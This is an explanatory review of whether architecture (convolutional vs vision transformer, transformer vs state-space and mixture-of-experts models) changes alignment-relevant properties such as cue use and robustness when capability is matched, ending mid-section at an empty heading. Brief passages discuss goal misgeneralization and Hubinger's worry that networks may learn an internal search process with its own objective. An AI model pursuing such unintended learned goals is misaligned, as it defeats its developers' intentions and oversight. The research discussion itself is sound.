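# Does Architecture Still Affect Alignment-Relevant Properties When Capability Is Matched?

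## What is compared, and what is held equal?

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to an input and the way those operations connect. Designers fix the architecture before training, which then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. Networks with different architectures can end up equally good at the same task. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, that both correctly label 85.5% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories. The choice between two such models could still matter for AI safety if they depend on different features of a photograph, fail on different inputs, or change differently when people try to correct them.

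A capability-matched comparison compares models that score about the same on a stated measure of performance. This definition does not specify which measure researchers use or what else they hold equal.

### How each architecture processes an input

A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters, typically a few pixels wide, across the whole image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to the results. With each layer, a single output depends on a wider area of the image, so information from opposite corners is combined only in late layers. The usual representative is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer design from 2015. ConvNeXt is a modernised CNN.

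A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and applies attention. For each patch, attention computes a weight for every other patch and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights. Attention isn't restricted to neighbouring patches, so two patches at opposite ends of the image can exchange information in the first layer. DeiT, which appears in several comparisons, is a ViT with a training procedure that works with ImageNet as the only training data.

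Language transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. At each position, the model uses attention to weigh all the earlier tokens and retrieve information directly from them. It therefore has to keep a record of every earlier token, and that record grows as the text gets longer.

A state-space model (SSM), such as Mamba, reads the tokens in order and folds each one into a fixed-size state instead of keeping such a record. It predicts the next token from that state and the current token. This takes much less memory, but the model has only a compressed version of the earlier tokens to work from. For a text of about 8,000 tokens and models of one billion parameters, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) puts the transformer's record at 256 MiB and Mamba's state at 13.4 MiB.

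Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design closely related to state-space models, for every attention layer.

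A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) differs from an ordinary, or dense, transformer in its feed-forward part. In each layer of a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts. A small learned router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. An MoE therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number active for any one token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for a given token. Hybrid models can also contain experts, so the categories overlap.

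### Which properties matter for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including in untested situations. Several properties relevant to alignment cannot be inferred from a benchmark score.

One alignment-relevant property is cue use, meaning which features of an input determine the output. A classifier that identifies cats by the texture of their fur may pass every ordinary test but fail on a cat with unusual fur. Developers need to know which cues a model depends on to predict when it will fail.

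Robustness covers two kinds of difficult input. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit, to cause errors. It matters wherever people try to attack a system. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, which most deployed systems eventually receive.

Learned goals are the most direct link to alignment. An agent can do well throughout training by pursuing a goal that happens to coincide with the intended one there. If it then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Greater capability does not protect against this and may well make it worse.

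Interpretability is how easily people can work out what a network computes internally. Any plan to catch dangerous behaviour by inspecting a model depends on it, and tools developed on transformers may not work on a model without attention. The last property is the response to safety training, which covers whether further training makes a model refuse harmful requests, how easily someone can undo that training, and whether a small amount of bad data worsens the model's behaviour in other areas.

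### What "matched" can mean

Researchers can equalise accuracy, training loss, parameters, compute or data. Equalising one of these generally leaves the others free to differ, and some early comparisons equalised hardly anything. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that studies finding vision transformers more robust than CNNs had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with about 86 million. The training data, the number of passes through it and the augmentation (random alterations of the training images) differed too. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes, after which ResNet-50 scored 76.9% on ImageNet and DeiT-S 76.8%. The two still differed in optimizer and augmentation, and the transformer's advantage under adversarial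 attack vanished once the researchers gave the CNN parts of the transformer's set-up.

Vishniakov and colleagues used an even more closely matched pair. Their ConvNeXt has 89 million parameters and needs 15.4 billion operations per image; their ViT has 87 million and needs 17.5 billion. They avoided ResNet because ViTs usually get more advanced training and contain components that ResNet's designers did not have. But they used released models rather than training their own, so they could not control the number or quality of the images each was trained on.

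The conflict between the criteria is easier to see in language models, because one architecture may learn faster than another. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid (7.0 billion parameters) to be comparable with the transformer Olmo 3 (6.8 billion), using nearly the same recipe. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text after 35% fewer. If a researcher compares a safety property in the two finished models, the amount of training data is equal but the hybrid is more capable. Stopping the hybrid's training early can match the transformer's exam score or its loss, but not both, and either way the hybrid has trained on less data.

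Equal parameters do not guarantee equal compute either. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* calculates that at one billion parameters and 8,000 tokens of context, Mamba needs about 18% fewer operations per sample than a transformer. For MoEs, "equal parameters" is ambiguous because it can refer to total parameters or to the active parameters used for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that at equal total parameters, MoEs roughly matched dense models on world knowledge but trailed them on commonsense and mathematics. Earlier work that fixed the compute budget had found MoEs better throughout.

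### The architecture effect and the seed baseline

The quantity of interest can be written down. For a property P, two architectures A and B, and a level of capability c:

Effect(A, B; c) = E[P | A, c] − E[P | B, c]

P might be the share of altered images that a model still labels correctly. E[P | A, c] is the expected value of P, meaning its average over many training runs in which architecture A reaches capability c. These averages are for a particular dataset and training recipe, and the effect of architecture may be large under one recipe and absent under another.

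Comparing architectures takes many training runs of each, because two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. The seed is the number from which a program generates the random initial parameter values and the random order of the training data. The seed baseline is the amount by which a property varies between models that differ only in seed. If two CNNs from different seeds differ as much as a CNN and a ViT do, the difference between the CNN and the ViT is no evidence that architecture affects the property.

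Seed variation affects both whether an effect of architecture can be detected and whether it is large enough to matter in practice. With n runs per architecture and seed standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the standard error of the estimated effect is √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/n), so enough runs will establish even a tiny effect. But a developer who trains one model draws only one seed, so an architecture that is safer on average by a tenth of the seed standard deviation offers that developer very little.

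The size of the baseline depends heavily on what is measured. It is small for training loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points in ImageNet accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.23 points on a smaller, separately collected test set, and the best seed on one set was not the best on the other. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found training largely consistent, with a few outlying runs.

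Scores on individual skills are noisier. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that changing the seed of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model moved its scores on common benchmarks by 1 to 4 points, and by as much as 9 on one task that required extracting information from documents. Allen-Zhu concludes that most architectural differences at that scale disappear in the noise. An average over many tasks can hide such swings. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test were spread over 1.6 points. The paper studies the effect of first training on an artificial bracket language. On the grammar test, that effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a single seed could have suggested either that the training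 helped or that it hurt.

Models with similar pretraining losses can generalise very differently after fine-tuning, which is where much safety work takes place. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on geometric statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two line segments, using only groups of cities entirely inside or entirely outside the Americas, and tested it on groups that mixed the two regions. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models did well on new examples of the kind they had been fine-tuned on (median accuracy 0.89), but that accuracy was a poor guide to which models would generalise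 to the mixed groups.

Yang and Park tested only tiny transformers on an artificial task, so the sevenfold range can't be used as an estimate for a commercial system. But it shows how much two models can differ when they have the same architecture and data and almost the same loss. Yang and Park also found that the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed for most of the models they checked. A study that takes one released model per architecture and repeats only the fine-tuning will therefore probably underestimate the baseline, but that design is often the only affordable one for large language models.

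### The training recipe as a confounder

The training recipe is everything about training except architecture and data: the optimizer, augmentation, schedule and loss function. It is the main confounder because each architecture tends to be trained with its own recipe. CNNs are traditionally trained with one optimizer and light augmentation, and transformers with another optimizer and heavy augmentation, so a difference between two released models may come from the recipe or the architecture.

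Wightman and colleagues treat measured accuracy as a function of three things, architecture, training and noise, and their results give some idea of the proportions. The original recipe brought ResNet-50 to 75.3% on ImageNet. Their best one brought the unchanged architecture to 80.4%, a gain about fifty times the seed standard deviation. They then worked out a good 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, and trained each network with both:

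| ImageNet accuracy | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each architecture outperforms the other when both are trained with the recipe designed for it. The gap of 0.3 points in the first column is about twice the typical difference between two single runs, if DeiT-S varies with the seed as much as ResNet-50 does. The gap of 1.2 points in the second is well beyond that. Using the same recipe for both models can therefore favour one of them. Giving each architecture its own best recipe avoids this, but any property that depends on the recipe may then differ too. Training both architectures with both recipes, as Wightman and colleagues did, is more informative than either approach, but takes twice as many training runs.

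Sequence models have the same problem with the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on recall and copying. In the recall task, the model receives a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for each key in a query. Attention succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most settings and near perfectly in a narrow range. The coarser search in an earlier comparison could miss that range, which would make a tuning failure look like a limit of the architecture. This sensitivity may not be general, though. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that pure SSMs tolerated a surprisingly wide range of learning rates, while other SSM-heavy designs worked only in a narrow one.

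The line between recipe and architecture is a little blurred. Bai and colleagues count the activation function, a simple nonlinear step inside each layer, among the transformer's training choices, but it belongs to the architecture as defined above because the network applies it to every input. An architecture also has several components. Mamba-2 contains a small convolution that mixes each token with its immediate neighbours, and Allen-Zhu found that this convolution contributed more to performance than the state-space mechanism. Without it, Mamba-2 fell to the level of a much simpler recurrent design. A measured difference between "a transformer" and "an SSM" could therefore come from a component that a designer can add to either, and Allen-Zhu added such layers to both.

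### Equal averages, unequal skills

Even when the recipe and seeds are controlled, the score c may be an average that hides large differences. Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and a pure Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same hyperparameters. Mamba-2 had the higher average on six standard tasks (64.16 against 62.35), but it was slightly behind on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt (48.70 against 50.07) and could not reliably look up a number in a phone book. In the phone-book tests on models trained with fewer tokens, the transformer answered almost perfectly up to its full context of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba-2 began to make errors at around 500 tokens, a problem that more training did not fix.

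Whether two models count as matched in capability can depend on the format of the test. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU in the usual format, where the model has to choose a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the lettered options and scored the text of each answer instead, the gap was about one point.

Models with the same average loss can also differ on particular kinds of token. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) studied a transformer and a purely recurrent model of one billion parameters whose overall losses were about equal late in training. On tokens that completed a five-token sequence already present in the text, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher, so it gave the correct token roughly 10 to 18% less probability. It did better than the transformer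 on content words that could not be copied from earlier in the text, and the differences cancelled out in the average.

When two models are matched only on their benchmark average, the cause of a difference in safety can be unclear. Suppose an SSM doesn't follow a safety instruction at the start of a long prompt, and a transformer with the same average does. Safety training may have worked differently in the two architectures, or the SSM may have failed to retain the instruction, as it fails to retain phone numbers. To tell which, researchers have to match the models on the skill that the property requires, here recall over that distance, as well as on the average.

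## Why could architecture matter once performance is equal?

Two models matched on every relevant skill may still behave differently in new situations, because there are usually many functions that fit the same training examples but disagree on other inputs. Something besides the data then determines which of these functions a training run produces, and architecture is one candidate.

### Many solutions fit the same data

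D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, which uses a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit the counts identically, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude. In the simulation, the pair that the fitting produced depended on the arbitrary value of D it started from. Testing on more early case counts would not show which pair is right, because the same pairs would fit those counts too.

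In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right cue scores just as well as models that use other cues, but nothing in the procedure ensures that training will find it. This differs from a conflict between scoring well and behaving well. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on the resulting photographs than one that uses it.

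The problem also occurs at practical scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 50 different seeds. As in Wightman and colleagues' runs, ImageNet accuracy barely varied. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, however, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which seeds would perform best on altered images.

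These runs show that many solutions exist, but not that architecture affects which one a model learns. One of the experiments did vary the architecture. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using three types of recurrent unit and five seeds of each. All 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed some laboratory tests, the scores fell and spread out, by amounts that depended on both the type of unit and the seed.

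In another experiment, the random seed seemed to matter more. The scores of five copies of the language model BERT, differing only in seed, spanned 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes. That was more than the spread among the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in architecture, size and training data.

### A worked example

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A model with two learned weights is enough to show how architecture contributes to it. Each input has two features, x1 and x2. The model multiplies them by fixed numbers a and b, then by its learned weights w1 and w2, and adds the results:

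f(x) = w1·a·x1 + w2·b·x2

The fixed numbers a and b are the architecture, with (a, b) = (2, 1) in one model and (1, 2) in the other. In every training example, x1 and x2 are equal, and the correct answer is their shared value. A model therefore fits the training data perfectly whenever a·w1 + b·w2 = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy.

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. When x1 = x2, that effect is proportional to a for w1 and to b for w2. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio a to b throughout training and end at w1 = a/(a² + b²) and w2 = b/(a² + b²). This is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. The trained model computes

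f(x) = (a²x1 + b²x2)/(a² + b²)

With (2, 1), this is 0.8x1 + 0.2x2, and with (1, 2), it is 0.2x1 + 0.8x2. Both models are perfect on every input where the features agree, so no test drawn from the training distribution can distinguish them. When x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the first model outputs +0.6 and the second outputs −0.6.

If we add that input to the training data and label it by x1, its correct answer is 1. This requires a·w1 − b·w2 = 1 as well, and the only solution to both equations is w1 = 1/a and w2 = 0. Both models then output x1 alone.

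The training recipe and random seed also affect the result. The Adam optimizer rescales each weight's updates by their recent size, so here it moves both weights equally, which brings the two outputs closer together. Random starting weights add a component that training on the ambiguous data never corrects.

| Training | Output of (2, 1) on x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | Output of (1, 2) on the same input |
|---|---|---|
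| Gradient descent from zero | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Adam from zero | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Gradient descent from random weights (standard deviation 0.5) | +0.6, give or take 0.9 | −0.6, give or take 0.9 |
| Gradient descent with the separating example | +1 | +1 |

In the third row, the architectures differ on average, but a single run of each could easily show the opposite order. The fourth row assumes that training continues until the fit is perfect. If only one example in a thousand separates the features, gradient descent resolves the ambiguity about 1,600 times more slowly than it learns the rest, so a run that stops early will still show the influence of the architecture.

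### Does the bias fade in large models?

One reason to expect inductive bias to fade comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner starts with a prior (a degree of belief in each hypothesis) and updates it on evidence. With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering. For two hypotheses f and g,

log odds of f over g after training = log odds before training + Σ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, g)]

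where the sum runs over the training examples. If f and g make the same prediction on every training input, each term in the sum is zero. A billion such examples leave the odds where the prior put them.

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues from experiments that inductive biases still matter in very large models. He relies on double descent, a pattern in which error on new data falls as models grow, rises near the size at which they first become able to fit all their training data, and then falls again. Beyond that size every model fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain why larger models do better on new data. Hubinger attributes the improvement to an implicit prior set by the architecture and by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. If that prior favours simple solutions, a larger model may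 find a simpler one than a smaller model does.

Hubinger worried that a trained network might contain a search process with its own objective. A growing preference for simplicity could favour such a process, because it is a compact way to produce good behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related argument about human values. It argues that many training distributions may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives, because human values are complicated and learning can favour a simpler solution even over a more accurate one.

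One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that double descent disappears if developers stop training when validation performance stops improving, as they commonly do. That weakens double descent as evidence, but it does not show that bias is unimportant, since a model whose training stops early has also learned less from its data. Another commenter pointed out that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave is short to describe but not smooth. Gradient descent could therefore favour smooth functions without favouring compact search processes.

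Hubinger treats architecture and training method as one prior and does not compare architectures. A further comment gives a reason architectures might differ. An ordinary feed-forward network needs separate weights for each round of a repeated calculation, while a recurrent network can reuse the same weights. A search procedure that takes many rounds is therefore more compact in a recurrent network, and a preference for compactness would favour such a procedure more there than in a feed-forward network.

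### The case for convergence

The fourth row of the table also provides the simplest argument that architecture should stop mattering. One informative example was enough to make the two models identical, and modern training sets contain billions of varied examples. A wrong cue that matches the right one in most of them will probably differ from it in some.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a broader claim. A representation is the list of numbers by which a network encodes an input internally. They propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. They give three reasons:

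- Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so broader training leaves fewer possibilities.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, so different designs can reach the same one.
- Deep networks prefer simple solutions, and the preference strengthens with size.

Hubinger starts from nearly the same premise as the last reason but reaches the opposite conclusion. A strong bias makes models alike if every architecture is biased toward the same simple solution, but it keeps them different if what counts as simple depends on the architecture, as it does for the two models in the worked example. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether architectures share a bias.

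*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows mathematically how a shared bias could work. It covers a type of deep linear network, which has many layers but can compute only linear functions. The paper proves that two such networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representation up to a rotation, even when their widths, depths and training data differ. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. The proof also suggests at least six ways this agreement can break down.

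Huh and colleagues give their own derivation for an idealised world in which pictures and sentences are each a complete, one-to-one record of the same events. Their networks learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together. At the optimum, the similarity between the representations of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of how often the observations occur together to how often they would by chance. This quantity is the same for pictures and sentences, and it doesn't depend on the architecture, provided the network can express it. Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains, so the derivation holds only approximately in practice.

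Huh and colleagues mainly measure neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and data, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. They also expect systems built for a narrow purpose to be exceptions because they can rely on shortcuts.

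### How well has the hypothesis held up?

Much of the later work disputes the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that wider networks score higher on some similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but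 not on the overall layout.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. When all the inputs are connected into a tree with the smallest total length, more capable models share more of its links. The trend flattens as the lengths of those links are also required to match. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. They also question the correction that Gröger and colleagues used, because the CKA trend survived it when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones. They regard convergence of the overall layout as an open question.

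Even the local agreement between images and text is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten nearest neighbours that different models give the same item. When the collection searched for neighbours grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this. However, pairs of models for the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections. The low agreement between images and text therefore reflects the data more than the architecture.

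Comparisons of different architectures on the same kind of data are more relevant here, and they mostly favour convergence. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the transformer Pythia with the state-space model Mamba, each with 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's representations vary mainly along one dominant direction, while Mamba's are spread more evenly. In a hybrid model, the dominant direction grew stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed, which suggests that attention causes it. Yet Pythia and Mamba largely agreed on the nearest neighbours of individual tokens, and Pythia reached this agreement after about 4% of its training. The comparison did not include copies of each model trained from different seeds, so it doesn't show whether the remaining differences are larger than those between such copies.

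Two other comparisons report even closer agreement. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activity into separate features, and matched 99.98% of the middle-layer features of Mamba and Pythia on Wikipedia text. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) compared transformers and three kinds of recurrent network trained to predict sequences from known random processes. All four architectures learned essentially the same geometric arrangement, which was absent from untrained networks.

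But models with similar representations can still behave differently, as the worked example shows. On an ordinary training input where both features equal t, the first model's internal features are (2t, t) and the second's are (t, 2t). The dot product between the internal features for two such inputs, t and t′, is 5tt′ in both models, so the models match perfectly on any similarity measure based on these products. Yet they give opposite answers once the two input features are no longer equal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that two representations can have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ on another, so a claim of convergence applies only to the inputs that researchers tested.

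*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. In the example's training data, an internal feature that tracks x1 also tracks x2 equally well.

Some evidence of this gap also comes from real language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mainly in how they processed the input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), so part of the similarity came from shared architecture rather than learning.

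### What each view predicts

If the convergence view is right, the architecture effect should shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, even on inputs that separate cues that usually occur together. The seed baseline should shrink too, because runs with different seeds would reach a narrower range of solutions.

On the inductive-bias view, more data should shrink the effect only where the added data separate the cues. Making models larger without adding data could increase the bias's influence. Web-scale data may separate most everyday cues, in which case the two views predict the same result for ordinary tasks.

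D'Amour and colleagues provide an early test of the prediction about seeds. Besides ResNet-50, they examined a larger convolutional network that had first been trained on 300 million other images. The larger network was far more accurate on altered photographs, scoring 55.5% on pixelated ones compared with ResNet-50's 19.7%, but its runs were not consistently more alike. Its standard deviation across seeds was lower than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points versus 2.4) but higher on images with altered contrast (1.9 versus 0.8). The larger network's runs all started from the same pretrained model, so its results would probably have varied more if pretraining had also been repeated with different seeds.

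Researchers can test the predictions about architecture by comparing models with equal training loss on other kinds of text, or by training agents with different architectures on an ambiguous task. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin can be at the end of the level throughout training, so getting the coin and reaching the end coincide. The two views differ most about cases like this, where few or no training examples distinguish the intended goal from its substitute.

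## Do equally accurate image models rely on shape and texture to the same degree?

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same category, as x1 and x2 do in the worked example. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed that a model can classify many photographs correctly without using overall shape. They tested BagNets, CNNs whose features each depend on one small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

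### The cue-conflict test

To find out which cue a model uses, researchers need images in which the two disagree. Geirhos and colleagues made and used them as follows:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category, showing for instance elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly.
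2. They combined the two sets with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture using the local patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.
3. They ran each CNN on these images and translated its answer from ImageNet's thousand labels into one of the 16 categories.
4. They counted the answers that matched the shape (n_s) and those that matched the texture (n_t), and ignored all others.

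The score is the shape-based share of the answers that match either cue:

Shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Ten people took the same test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Three older CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

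Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet rather than from the architecture.

However, the two ResNet-50s were not matched in capability. The one trained on stylized images labelled only 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7% but removed most of the shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 22.9% for the fine-tuned model and 22.2% for the standard one.

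### How much the recipe changes shape bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of copies of a small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in their design prevents them from using shape.

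Hermann and colleagues then varied the data augmentation while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The standard recipe crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts off the outline of the object. They added image changes that make texture less reliable, and later limited the cropping. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
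|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell by more than five points over the full 43-point increase. Capability is matched in the first three rows, where the recipe alone raised shape bias by 11 points. Hermann and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained a ResNet-50 with the augmentation and training schedule of SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Its shape bias was 40.4% at 76.3% accuracy, compared with 21.9% at 75.8% for its counterpart with ordinary training.

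The same paper also tested whether convolution itself causes texture bias, by comparing ResNet-50 with a version that uses attention instead. With the same hyperparameters, the attention version scored 20.2% and the ordinary one 23.2%. Only about 750 of the 1,200 usable test images produced a shape or texture answer in each network. If the images are independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of images alone. The attention was also local, covering a small neighbourhood around each position. The result therefore suggests that convolution itself matters little, but it does not show whether a ViT's ability to connect distant patches matters.

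A less prominent result in the same paper is better evidence for an effect of architecture. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the remaining layers to classify ImageNet images. The two networks were almost equally accurate (44.8% and 44.4%), but AlexNet's shape bias was 47.0% and ResNet-50's was 32.3%. Both are CNNs, so shape bias can differ substantially at nearly equal accuracy even within one broad type of architecture.

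### Early comparisons with vision transformers

When ViTs appeared, researchers expected them to depend more on shape than convolutional networks do, because attention can relate distant parts of an object. Two studies supported this. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, 2021) compared several ViTs with a ResNet after pretraining on the same large image collection, and found more shape bias in the ViTs. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, 2021) found more shape bias in DeiT-S than in the similarly sized ResNet-50. The architectures had different training recipes, as in the early robustness studies that Bai and colleagues criticised.

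The pattern looked less consistent in a larger survey. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) ran the cue-conflict test on 20 released models. A ViT with 75.7% ImageNet accuracy had a shape bias of 49.1%, nearly twice the 26.2% of a ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy, though the ViT had more than three times as many parameters. But the smallest Swin scored 25.2%. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. DeiT-S, which has slightly fewer parameters than the smallest Swin and was about a percentage point less accurate, scored 38.3%.

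Swin's low score would make sense if how far each layer reaches across the image matters more than whether it uses convolution or attention. The training recipe could also explain it, since the recipe affects transformers too. Morrison and colleagues measured 49.1% for the base ViT and 42.3% for the base DeiT, which differ mainly in training.

### Pairs with equal accuracy

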